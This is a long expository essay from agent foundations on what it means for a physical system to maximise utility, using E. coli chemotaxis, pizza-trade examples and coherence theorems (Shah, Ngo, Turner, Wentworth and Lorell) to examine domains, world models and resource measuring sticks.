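# When is a physical system a utility maximiser? Which variables, whose model, and what measuring stick

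## What it means to ask whether a physical system maximises utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe how people and firms choose. A person or firm maximises utility by taking the available option with the highest number, or the highest average number when chance affects the outcome. People also talk this way about things that do not choose in any ordinary sense. Biologists describe a bacterium as seeking food, and traders describe a market as wanting a higher return for risk. Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers look for a mathematical account of agents and their goals, and they want to know when such descriptions of a physical system are true and what would make them false.

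To say whether a physical system maximises utility, we first have to choose what the utility function takes as input, whose model of the world contains those inputs, and what counts as a sacrifice when the system trades one outcome for another. A bacterium is simple enough to show why each choice matters.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

When a grain of sugar dissolves in a dish of water containing the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the sugar spreads out, thinner with distance, and the cells soon gather round the grain. This is chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals. Each cell has only two moves. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second (a run), then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random direction. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a study of the receptors behind this behaviour, gives these durations.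 As *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains, the cell compares concentrations over time as it moves, rather than between its front and its back. It tumbles less when the concentration is rising and more when it is falling, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and the cell's random walk drifts towards the sugar.

When an attractant molecule binds to a receptor on the outside of the cell, it slows an enzyme on the inside, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein named CheY. CheY with phosphate attached makes the cell tumble, so less of it means longer runs. Other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, and the number of methyl groups serves as a memory of the concentration a few seconds ago. This memory produces what *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls perfect adaptation: once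 the concentration levels off, the tumbling rate returns to its usual value, however high or low the concentration is.

### Expected utility

A run takes the cell into richer water only with some probability, so a plain ranking of outcomes is not enough to rank the moves. The standard rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, uses the probability $P_A(o)$ of each outcome $o$ on the supposition that the agent chooses act $A$. The expected utility of the act is the sum

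$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

and a maximiser takes the act for which this sum is largest.

Some invented figures show the rule at work. Let the outcome be richer water one second from now, with utility 1, or poorer water, with utility 0. Suppose the concentration has been rising, so that another second of running leads to richer water with probability 0.7, while a tumble, which randomises the direction, gives 0.5. Running has expected utility 0.7 and tumbling 0.5, and the maximiser runs. If the concentration has been falling, running gives 0.3 and tumbling still gives 0.5, and the maximiser tumbles. That is roughly what *E. coli* does. (With three or more outcomes the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, because the sum weighs one gap against another.)

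This example is not enough to show that the bacterium is a utility maximiser, because the bacterium did not supply the list of outcomes or the probabilities. Someone chose "richer or poorer water in one second" as the outcomes and wrote down a probability for each. Decision theorists often read such probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief. That is natural enough for a person, but it is much less clear what a bacterium's degrees of belief would be.

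### What the function takes as input

Before listing outcomes, one has to choose the system's boundary, the line between system and environment across which observations enter and actions leave. For *E. coli*, the obvious boundary is the cell membrane. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* divides the cell's chemotaxis machinery into receptors in the membrane, a circuit of signalling proteins inside, and motors that turn the flagella, the filaments the cell swims with. With this boundary, the observations are whatever binds to the receptors, and the actions are the two ways the motors can turn, counter-clockwise for a run and briefly reversed for a tumble.

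The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* turns this picture into a general scheme. The scheme has four sets (environmental states, observations, internal states and actions) and four maps that link them in a circle. The environment produces an observation, the observation changes the internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can take any of the four sets as its input. The essay's examples include a paperclip maximiser, which scores states of the environment, and a "twitch-bot", which scores only its own twitching.

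The set of things a utility function takes as input is its domain. The bacterium has several candidates:

| Domain | One utility function on it |
|---|---|
| Its actions | seconds spent running |
| The state of its receptors | number of receptors with an attractant molecule attached |
| Sugar taken up by a set time | milligrams absorbed in the first hour |
| Number of descendants | living descendants after a week |

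An experimenter could put into the dish a grain of a substance that fits the sugar receptor but that the cell cannot digest. The cell would swim up the gradient exactly as before. It would look close to optimal if scored on receptor binding. It would do badly if scored on sugar taken up, because it has swum to a place with nothing to eat, and its count of descendants would suffer too. It was never optimal if scored on seconds of running, because a cell that never tumbled would beat it. The scores differ even though the swimming is the same, so a biologist who calls the chemotaxis pathway optimal has picked a quantity to score, such as how well the pathway filters noise. A cell could filter noise very well and still leave few descendants.

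Each of the four functions in the table could be replaced by a function of histories. A history is the full sequence of a system's actions and observations, not just the state it ends in. Two cells may both finish beside the grain, one after a nearly straight approach and the other after a long detour. Unlike a function of final states, a function of histories can score these two cells differently. There are also far more histories than final states. If each second the cell senses either "rising" or "falling" and then either runs or tumbles, there are $4^{10}$ possible ten-second histories, just over a million. Richens, Abel and colleagues use a domain of this kind in *General agents need world models*, where they define goals over trajectories, which are sequences of states through time. A goal might be to reach one of a set of target states within a time limit, and goals can be chained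 so that one must be achieved before the next.

The boundary between agent and environment is less clear-cut than the scheme above suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The bacterium's flagella stick out into the water, and the sugar that crosses its membrane becomes part of the cell. The scheme therefore counts "sugar taken up" as an internal state, though most people would think of food as something in the environment. The later post *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* keeps the division into agent, external world and the interactions between them, but treats it as a partition that the agent induces, and includes a model of the agent in the agent's own beliefs.

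### In whose model the inputs exist

Distance from the grain is a variable, and a variable belongs to some description of the world. A world model is the probabilistic description that a system uses, or that someone says it uses, to make choices. A biologist's model of the dish includes the grain's position, a concentration that falls with distance from the grain, the cell's position and heading, and noise at the receptors. Whatever model the cell has must fit into its chemistry, which can be described without mentioning a grain. Methyl groups record recent concentrations, and receptor activity reflects how the current concentration compares with them.

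A latent variable in a world model is one that the model's user infers but never directly observes. The grain's position and the true direction of the gradient are both latent for anything in the cell's situation, since receptors respond only to the molecules that attach to them. If a biologist writes a utility function that rewards nearness to the grain, and nothing in the cell stands for the grain, then the function depends on a variable that is in the biologist's model but not in the cell's.

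The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the same point about people on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). When the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that human values assign numbers to worlds, Wentworth replied that the inputs are random variables in a person's model of the world, and that these variables need not correspond to anything in particular outside the model. He had already described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), taking the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski. The problem is to say what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a system's world model. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts has a utility function with an input that may correspond to nothing.

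### What counts as a cost

Once the domain and the model are fixed, an observer still has to work out which outcomes the system ranks higher, usually by seeing what it gives up to get them. This works if there is a measuring stick, which is a resource whose amounts add and of which more is better, other things equal. Spending such a resource reveals a preference, as when a customer pays to swap one pizza topping for another.

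For a bacterium, the natural candidate for a measuring stick is energy. Amounts of energy add, and a cell with more in reserve can generally do more. If a cell burns energy to move from one patch of water to another, an observer who measures in energy will record that the cell ranks the second patch higher. This is harder to interpret when the outcome is sugar taken up, because the cell gets its energy from sugar, so what it gains and what it gives up are both energy. Time could also serve as the measuring stick, and it could give a different result. A cell that swims slowly uses less energy but more time than one that swims fast, so which of them looks wasteful depends on the measure.

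Either way, the observer has assumed that the cell is better off with more of the resource, and so has already treated the cell as something with interests. The measuring-stick problem is how to recognise such a resource in a physical system without first assuming an agent that wants it.

### Where the question came from

Wentworth told Filan in the AXRP interview that he came to these questions from biology and from finance at about the same time. Biologists, he noticed, say that *E. coli* gathers information, keeps an internal model and makes decisions, but the mathematics they write down is a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities in the cell change. The organism has around 4,400 genes, so the full system is enormous, and nobody had a method for starting from the equations and recovering the goals and the model. (His account of the chemistry gave phosphate groups on the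 receptor the job of tracking the sugar level over time. The memory is in the methyl groups.)

The puzzle was sharper in finance. A coherence theorem links avoiding needless loss to maximising some utility function. Financial markets are famously hard to extract free money from, so by that reasoning a market ought to have a utility function. Wentworth looked for one and instead found a result that economists call the non-existence of a representative agent. Suppose a group of traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and they trade with outsiders until they hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange Apple for Google depends on the sequence of trades, because different sequences leave different traders rich.

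Wentworth had no numerical example to hand, but here is a simple one. One trader always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple and 20% in Google, another does the reverse, and together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally wealthy, half of their combined wealth is in each company, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the trader who favours Apple has seven ninths of the wealth, two thirds of the combined wealth is in Apple and one third in Google, so one Apple share trades for two Google shares. Total holdings are the same in both cases, but a utility function over total holdings would have to give a single exchange rate at 150 shares of each. The market therefore has no such function, even though each trader may be perfectly consistent, so total holdings are the wrong domain, or at least too small a one.

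Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, generalised the complaint. A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour. For each theorem, he asked what it assumes and what it derives about the parts of an agent, the connections between them, and their relation to the underlying physical system. He found that the field used several different answers to the question of what goals take as inputs. Coherence theorems imply utilities over the outcomes of bets, with the bets specified in advance as part of the environment. AI researchers often define utilities over states of the world or over trajectories. Human goals seem to be over latent variables in people's world models. The mismatch matters because people cite the theorems to support models whose inputs the theorems do not cover. For example, anyone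 who applies a coherence theorem to a bacterium has to decide what will stand in for the bets.

A few days later, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), posted under his forum name johnswentworth, he called the inputs to goals a blind spot of economists and AI researchers. When a reader asked what the problem was, he returned to the example of *E. coli* and asked what its world model and utility function are. Some choices of model and function make it trivially true that the bacterium maximises expected utility. He wanted to find the sense in which *E. coli* comes close to being a maximiser and a rock does not.

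### The main views and where they part

There are four views of what it means for a physical system to maximise utility. The most deflationary is that every system maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about a bacterium from being told that it does. A second view is that the claim becomes informative once we name a resource and check whether the system wastes it. A third is that the utility function's inputs are variables in the system's own world model, so we must know the model before we can state the function. A fourth is that a utility maximiser is any system that an observer can predict best by treating it as one.

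Their defenders disagree on three points. The first is whether some variables are better candidates for the domain than others, or whether an observer may pick any convenient ones. The second is whether anyone can find a measuring stick in a physical system without first assuming that there is an agent in it. The third is whether watching what a system does can settle whether it maximises utility, or whether an investigator has to examine its internals and find the model there.

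## The view that every system maximises some utility function

Whatever a system does, we can write down a utility function that it maximises, because we can assign the highest utility to exactly that behaviour.

### Rewarding a system for what it does

A policy is a rule that gives a system's next action for every history it might have had so far. Take any policy $\pi$ that leaves nothing to chance, and define a utility function on complete histories:

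$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(h_{<t}) \text{ at every step } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_{<t}$ is the history before that step. A system that follows $\pi$ always scores 1, whatever its environment and whatever probabilities we assign to its observations. No history scores more than 1, so no other policy has a higher expected utility.

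Suppose a bacterium chooses three times between running and tumbling, which gives eight possible action sequences. For simplicity, suppose that whatever it does, it senses a rising concentration before the first two choices and a falling one before the third. A normal cell (made a little more reliable than a real one) runs, runs and then tumbles. An imaginary mutant with reversed responses tumbles, tumbles and then runs.

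| Action sequence | Function built for the normal cell | Function built for the mutant | Constant function |
|---|---|---|---|
| run, run, tumble | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tumble, tumble, run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mutant swims away from food, but it maximises its function exactly as well as the normal cell maximises its own. A rock does equally well with a function that gives 1 to the histories in which it stays put, because staying put is its only action. Wentworth wanted a sense in which *E. coli* comes close to being a maximiser and a rock does not, and this definition clearly doesn't provide one. The even simpler constant function in the last column gives every history the same number, so no option ever beats another and every system maximises it.

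None of these functions helps predict what a cell will do, because we had to know the normal cell's behaviour already to fill in its column. They also leave no room for differences of degree. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats agency as a matter of degree, with examples from a thermostat to a chess engine, and accepts that a calculator has no goals of its own. Yet each of these three systems perfectly maximises its own history-matching function.

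The same trick works when the function scores each step instead of the whole history. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this for Markov decision processes, which are models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For any policy in any such process, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Under the reward function used in the proof, any other policy that takes only actions the original might take in the same state is also optimal. A deterministic policy is therefore the only optimal one under its reward function. But a real bacterium behaves partly at random. If we model it as having some chance of making either move in every state, every policy is optimal under the reward function built for it, just as every policy is optimal under a constant function.

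An observer who insists on a sensible utility function can still fit any behaviour if they are free to choose which beliefs to attribute to the system. Suppose the function gives 1 for running when the concentration is rising or tumbling when it is falling, and 0 for the reverse. The mutant does badly by this function, but the observer can still call it a maximiser by assuming it believes that the concentration is falling whenever it is rising. Zambrano (2005) proved a general result of this kind in economics. If an analyst sees only a sequence of actions, and knows nothing about the decision maker's payoffs or beliefs, then any sequence could be the choice of someone maximising utility over time. On his account, how much the hypothesis of utility maximisation predicts depends on what the analyst knows about the decision maker's situation.

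### Coherence without goals

In AI alignment, this construction came up as an answer to an argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Imagine a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. His strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if an agent does not defeat itself in ways like this, we can view it as having consistent utilities. He adds that we may have to view a powerful machine intelligence this way even if it is not perfectly coherent, because we could not spot its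 mistakes.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this conclusion is true but places no limit on behaviour. He argued that people who worry about utility maximisers are worried about goal-directed behaviour, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, which maximises a function that rewards its own twitches. It is hard to see what exploiting this robot would mean, since it has no preferences in the everyday sense. Shah concluded that we cannot infer that an agent has goals from knowing that it is intelligent or that it maximises some expected utility. He did think people were likely to build machines with goals, but he based this on reasons about the people building them rather than on the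 theorems.

Critics have mostly accepted the logic of Shah's argument but disputed how much follows from it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces the argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He calls it technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disputes Shah's conclusion, but AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank that history above all others.

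Biology gives a good reason to expect bacteria not to swim in circles. A bacterium that burned its energy this way would leave fewer descendants, and natural selection would remove it, however highly its own history-matching function scored the circles. But this reason depends on scoring histories by descendants, so the domain comes from facts about selection rather than from the coherence theorem.

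### States or trajectories

Richard Ngo looked for a version of Yudkowsky's claim that would rule something out. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he starts from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concern preferences between lotteries, that is, between assignments of probabilities to outcomes. There are four:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
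- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function. Ngo points out that these are preferences between hypothetical options at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what an agent does over time. To get from one to the other, we have to say what the outcomes are. Ngo considers two candidates, the state of the world at an instant and the world's whole trajectory.

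His test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences look incoherent if outcomes are snapshots, because he has paid $150 to get back to where he was. But if outcomes are trajectories, he may prefer the round trip to staying put. No set of observed choices can be incoherent over trajectories because, as in Shah's construction, some utility function always ranks the trajectories containing those choices highest.

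Ngo also finds problems with using snapshots. Some reasonable aims do not show up in any snapshot. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and there may be no single moment that contains the evidence that this happened. Shah suggested to him the case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Snapshots also fail to rule out the round trip, which was the reason for choosing them. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey, so strictly speaking he is in a new state, and the axioms allow him to value it more than the old one.

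The same applies to a bacterium that swims from one patch of water through two others and back again. It returns with less energy, a different pattern of methyl groups on its receptors, and less time left before it divides. Its complete physical state never repeats. We can count it as having returned to an earlier state only if we decide that location is all that matters.

Ngo concludes that coherence over snapshots rules out behaviour only after we have sorted the snapshots by the features that people consider important, and that the standard arguments fail once we do this. He would stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he no longer trusted his two definitions but still endorsed the overall argument. I think his criticism of formal coherence holds even if the definitions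 are wrong, since it relies only on the fact that the axioms don't specify what an outcome is.

Another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, has shown how much depends on the choice of outcomes even when an agent's preferences are coherent. If we shuffle which outcome holds which place in any coherent ranking, the new ranking is just as coherent. We can then count how many of all the possible shuffles favour a given action.

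Suppose a bacterium in a narrow channel must turn left or right, and then makes two more run-or-tumble choices. The left branch is a dead end with only one place where the cell can finish, and the right branch has three. If the outcomes are the four finishing places, there are 24 ways to rank them without ties, and the best place is on the right in 18 of these, or three quarters. If the outcomes are instead complete sequences of actions, there are eight. Four of these begin with a left turn, because running into the wall of the dead end and tumbling against it count as different actions even though the cell stays where it is. The best sequence therefore begins with a left turn in half of all rankings, so knowing that the cell has coherent preferences over sequences gives us no reason to expect one turn rather than the other.

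Turner's general result is similar. Knowing that an agent is coherent over histories of actions and observations doesn't help us predict what it will do. Knowing that it is coherent over states can help, because in the settings his theorems cover, most rankings favour actions that keep more options open, such as staying alive. This is evidence about an agent whose goal is unknown, and the three quarters in the example depends on treating every shuffle as equally likely. Evolution did not pick the bacterium's responses by shuffling, so anyone who knows some of the cell's chemistry has better evidence.

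### Splitting outcomes

Philosophers had met the problem earlier, in arguments about human choice. The standard example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), in which a man named Maurice seems to have circular preferences. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

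Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, which makes it a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. From best to worst, his ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice, so his preferences no longer form a circle. But anyone can remove any circle this way. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no choice is ever inconsistent with another, because no two choices ever involve quite the same outcome.

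After the split, transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer home without cowardice to home with it. But nobody could ever offer him that choice. If he is at home after turning down Rome, his alternative was Rome, not the other way of being at home. His behaviour therefore cannot reveal a preference between the two that would make him inconsistent.

Broome would limit the splitting by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, he may count them as two outcomes, and his preferences are consistent. If his only ground were that the two offers came on different days of the week, he might not be entitled to split them, and his preferences would still be circular.

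This gives the axioms content again, but we have to know what is rational to care about before we can test for consistency. That is a much bigger problem for someone who wants a purely physical test than for Broome, who was writing about people and what is good for them, where reasons are already part of the subject. Suppose a cell picks patch A over B, B over C, and C over A. We have to decide whether "A with B nearby" and "A with C nearby" are different outcomes. The cell's receptors may well respond differently in the two cases, but that shows only that the cell is sensitive to the difference, not that the difference justifies a preference. We could replace "rational to care about" with "makes a difference to the number of descendants", which would make the test physical. But then we would have chosen the quantity to score, just as the biologist who called the chemotaxis pathway optimal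 did.

### What Shah and Wentworth agree on

Shah and Wentworth argued about this in the comments under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, using *E. coli* as one example. Wentworth called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. He described a coherence theorem as turning some notion of resources and outcomes into a claim about maximising utility. We can make the claim fit any system, but only by choosing an uninteresting notion of resources and outcomes. Even a bacterium has limited resources to use efficiently, and he expected coherence theorems to yield non-trivial predictions about one searching for food. He counted it in the approach's favour that these predictions could be false, because we would then learn something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it, and might be led to a better theorem.

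Shah agreed with most of this. He said that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems do have content once we assume one. He had been criticising the abstract argument that infers that a system is dangerous from the fact that it is intelligent. Wentworth accepted that and said the two basically agreed, but he still complained that many of Shah's readers had come away thinking coherence arguments were much harder to apply usefully than they are.

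They also agreed that the claim stops being vacuous when we know a system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations it never meets. I think this is true only if we hold the outcomes fixed, so that the same outcome can come up in more than one choice. Otherwise the history-matching function still fits, because it uses the whole policy and so already covers what the cell would have done in dishes it never swam in.

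Suppose a cell is in a dish with two wells, A and B, and can reach either from anywhere. It always finishes in A when released on the left and in B when released on the right. If the cell maximises a function whose domain is the final well, that function must give A and B the same number. The cell therefore doesn't maximise any function of the final well that ranks one above the other. Someone could still claim that it does by scoring "A from the left" separately from "A from the right", but that is a different claim, because the domain now includes where the cell started.

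The claim that this cell maximises some utility function is trivial, and no experiment could refute it. A claim that it maximises a utility function over the final well need not be trivial, if we exclude the constant function, which can be defined on any domain. Wentworth's *a simple toy coherence theorem*, which assigns value only to final states, singles out the same case. We cannot tell from the two-well experiment whether the cell is indifferent and goes to whichever well is nearer, or sometimes swims past one well to reach the other. To find out, we would have to measure the resources the cell uses on the way.

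## The view that a resource gives the question content

A cell that swims past one well to reach another uses extra energy, and anyone who claims that it ranks the two wells equally has to explain why it does so. In 2022 Wentworth used this kind of evidence in a general argument. He argued that calling a system a utility maximiser gains content once we name a resource and check whether the system wastes it. His own example used money and pizza.

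### Three trades for three dollars

A trader with an anchovy pizza pays $1 to swap it for pepperoni. She pays another $1 to swap the pepperoni for mushroom, and another to swap the mushroom for anchovy. She now has the topping she began with and $3 less.

If each payment shows that she ranks the new topping above the old one, a utility function $u$ over toppings would need

$$u(\text{anchovy})<u(\text{pepperoni})<u(\text{mushroom})<u(\text{anchovy}),$$

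and no number is less than itself. So either the trader has no utility function over toppings, or more money is not better for her when the topping stays the same. She could still have a utility function over her history of swaps, since we can always construct one to match a history.

Yudkowsky's diner made a similar circle of trades and lost a penny. Wentworth spelled out the properties money needs for the loss to count. More of it must be better, other things equal, or the trader would have no reason to mind being $3 down. Amounts must also add across decisions, so that three payments of $1 make a loss of $3. Many quantities don't add. Combining two equal glasses of equally sweet water gives twice as much sugar as one glass but the same concentration, so an observer measuring how much sugar a bacterium has used should count molecules.

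An observer who infers preferences from how a system uses a resource can also check for waste. A system is wasteful if it could have reached the same outcome using less of the resource, however the things it was uncertain about turned out. A wasteful system does not maximise any utility function over those outcomes for which that resource is a measuring stick.

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that circular preferences are inconsistent whether or not anyone pays for them. Someone asked in reply why a circle that costs nothing would be a problem. A person who is indifferent between three toppings could also keep swapping them in a circle, but would not pay to do so, so payments rule out indifference as the explanation.

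Ngo's traveller, who paid $150 to end up back in San Francisco, has no utility function over cities if money is the measuring stick. We cannot infer from his spending which other outcomes he might care about. So with a measuring stick we can find evidence against a claim about a domain we have chosen, but we still have to choose the domain ourselves.

Wentworth preferred resources such as money and energy to arbitrary quantities because they help with a very wide range of goals. A system that wastes them will usually be worse at steering the world towards any particular outcome. He called this argument intuitive rather than mathematical, and it leaves open how to recognise a resource in unfamiliar physics. It also has exceptions, such as a machine whose purpose is to run down batteries, which would fail the energy test because its goal requires using up energy.

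### Amounts that add and utility that doesn't

One reader of the essay took a measuring stick to be a resource that a system values in proportion to its amount, and objected that people get less and less from each extra unit of almost any resource. Other readers pointed out that the dollars have to add but utility does not have to be proportional to them, and one described people's utility for money as close to logarithmic. Suppose the trader's utility is some number for her topping plus the natural logarithm of her dollars. If she starts with $10, her three trades leave the first part unchanged and lower the second from $\ln 10$, about 2.30, to $\ln 7$, about 1.95. She would also lose utility under any other increasing function of money.

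Diminishing returns do limit what we can learn from a price. If she has $10 and will pay at most $1 for a better topping, the improvement is worth $\ln 10-\ln 9$ to her. With $1,000 she would pay up to $100 for the same improvement, because $\ln 1000-\ln 900$ is the same number, even though her ranking of the toppings hasn't changed. Her spending therefore shows which topping she ranks higher, but to learn by how much, we also need to know how her utility depends on her wealth. A starving cell and a fed one might likewise use different amounts of energy to reach the same well, even if they rank the wells the same way.

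### Value only at the end

The argument also works without trades or money. In 2024 Wentworth and David Lorell published a toy coherence theorem about a system that moves between states in discrete steps. The current state and the system's action determine the next state, and only the state at a final time $T$ has any utility. They proved that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same utility, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices conflict in a way that links all the final states.

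The proof works backwards from the end. Let $U(s)$ be the utility of finishing in state $s$, and let $V_t(s)$ be the highest final utility that the system can secure from state $s$ at time $t$. Then

$$V_T(s)=U(s),\qquad V_t(s)=\max_{s'\text{ reachable from }s}V_{t+1}(s').$$

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that from state $x$ the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and that from state $y$, at the same time step, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. If the policy is optimal, the first move requires $V(A)\ge V(B)$ and the second requires $V(B)\ge V(A)$, so the two values are equal. Since $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ are the utilities of the final states that the policy reaches from A and B, those final states must have the same utility. Other conflicts of this kind give other equalities, and if the equalities connect all the final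 states, $U$ is constant.

If the policy's choices do not force all final states to have equal utility, some non-constant utility function also fits those choices. To construct one, we group final states whose utilities the choices force to be equal. Choices between groups cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would force those groups to have equal utility, and they would already be one group. We can therefore order the groups consistently with every choice and use each group's position as its utility.

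In an extreme case, a system could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. Only a constant function fits, because the system stays in each state when it could have moved to any other. A rock also stays where it is, but it has no other move, so every function of the final state fits. A cell that reaches the sugar from wherever it starts fits a function that ranks the sugar highest and conflicts with one that ranks it below somewhere else the cell could have gone. This goes some way towards the distinction Wentworth wanted. The rock and the cell are both optimal for some function of the final state, but only the cell's behaviour rules any functions out.

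### Checking a table of values

Some systems store estimates of $V$ and use them to choose. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows how to check such a table for consistency. (A cache is a store of results that a program keeps so that it need not work them out again.) His example is a game that starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and lasts ten turns. On each turn the player has four moves:

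- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

A move that would take the number out of range does nothing, and only the final number earns points. From 23 the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so a correct table must satisfy

$$V_5(23)=\max\{V_6(23),\,V_6(25),\,V_6(22),\,V_6(70)\}.$$

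This kind of condition is a Bellman equation. We can check it from five entries without knowing how many points each final number earns, because the points enter only at the last turn. The conditions therefore depend on the available moves, not on the player's goal. If the whole table satisfies them and its last entries match the points, a player who always moves to the highest entry gets the best possible final score.

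A system whose values break these conditions may still maximise a utility function over final states, so Wentworth's conclusion that it does not is slightly too strong. Suppose we take a correct table and add 5 to every entry for turn 6. The equation above now fails, but the player makes the same moves as before, because the values of all the options have gone up by the same amount. An inconsistent table is therefore only a reason to check whether the system's choices conflict.

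### Why a reward at every step makes the theorem trivial

The toy theorem assumes that nothing before the final time has utility. If we are free to add a reward at every step, we can make any policy optimal, as we could by matching histories.

We can also make any table consistent, as a comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out. Fill in the values $V$ however you like, and give a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ the reward

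$$r_t(s,s')=V_t(s)-V_{t+1}(s').$$

(The comment has this subtraction the wrong way round.) The reward for a step plus the value of the state it leads to is then always $V_t(s)$, so the table is consistent and every move is equally good. If we subtract 1 from the reward for every move that a given policy does not make, that policy becomes the only optimal one.

Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. If we can put charges wherever we like, we can produce any field. In a region with no charges, the laws of electricity allow far fewer fields. Similarly, a goal that concerns only a distant outcome restricts what a system can do on the way there. Rewards along the way can be informative too, if we fix them in advance. For example, a rule of one point per second for each occupied receptor would let us make definite predictions about a bacterium. The theorem becomes trivial when we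 can choose the rewards after seeing the behaviour.

The theorem extends to policies that are only nearly optimal, where a conflict shows that two values are approximately equal. The theorem does not extend to systems that cannot observe their current state, because they cannot look up that state's value. A bacterium, for example, never observes its own position, so a theorem for bacteria would ideally derive the cell's beliefs as well as its values. Wentworth and Lorell leave that problem open.

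### When one of the choices costs energy

How much a conflict rules out depends on how we treat ties. In another example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If we assume that a system picks at random between options of equal value, its fixed choices show strict preferences, and no values fit them. If we assume only that a system never picks a lower value over a higher one, all three items have the same value.

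Once a choice uses up a resource, we no longer need to settle how to treat ties. Suppose a cell with 10 units of energy can start in either of two chambers, each with channels to wells A and B. From chamber 1, reaching either well takes 2 units. From chamber 2, reaching A takes 2 units and reaching B takes 3.

| Starting chamber | What the cell does | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reaches A with 8 units left | reach B with 8 units left |
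| 2 | reaches B with 7 units left | reach A with 8 units left |

If we ignore energy, the cell could be indifferent between A and B. If the outcome also includes the energy left, the choice in chamber 1 requires $U(A,8)\ge U(B,8)$ and the choice in chamber 2 requires $U(B,7)\ge U(A,8)$. Together they give $U(B,7)\ge U(B,8)$, so having less energy in well B would be at least as good for the cell as having more. If more energy is better, no utility function over wells and remaining energy fits both choices.

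Losing one extra unit of energy is enough for the argument, which does not assume that twice as much energy is twice as good. If the cell had gone to A from chamber 2 as well, there would have been no conflict. A biologist could still reply that one unit makes no difference to a well-fed cell, or that the cell went to B by accident. Repeating the experiment with larger energy losses and many more cells would test both replies.

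### Outcomes without a price

In AI alignment, people have used coherence theorems to argue about future machines. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales describes a simple argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do cognitive tasks to a high enough level, will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The argument usually relies on theorems which supposedly show that any agent that does not behave this way is liable to follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that there are no such theorems.

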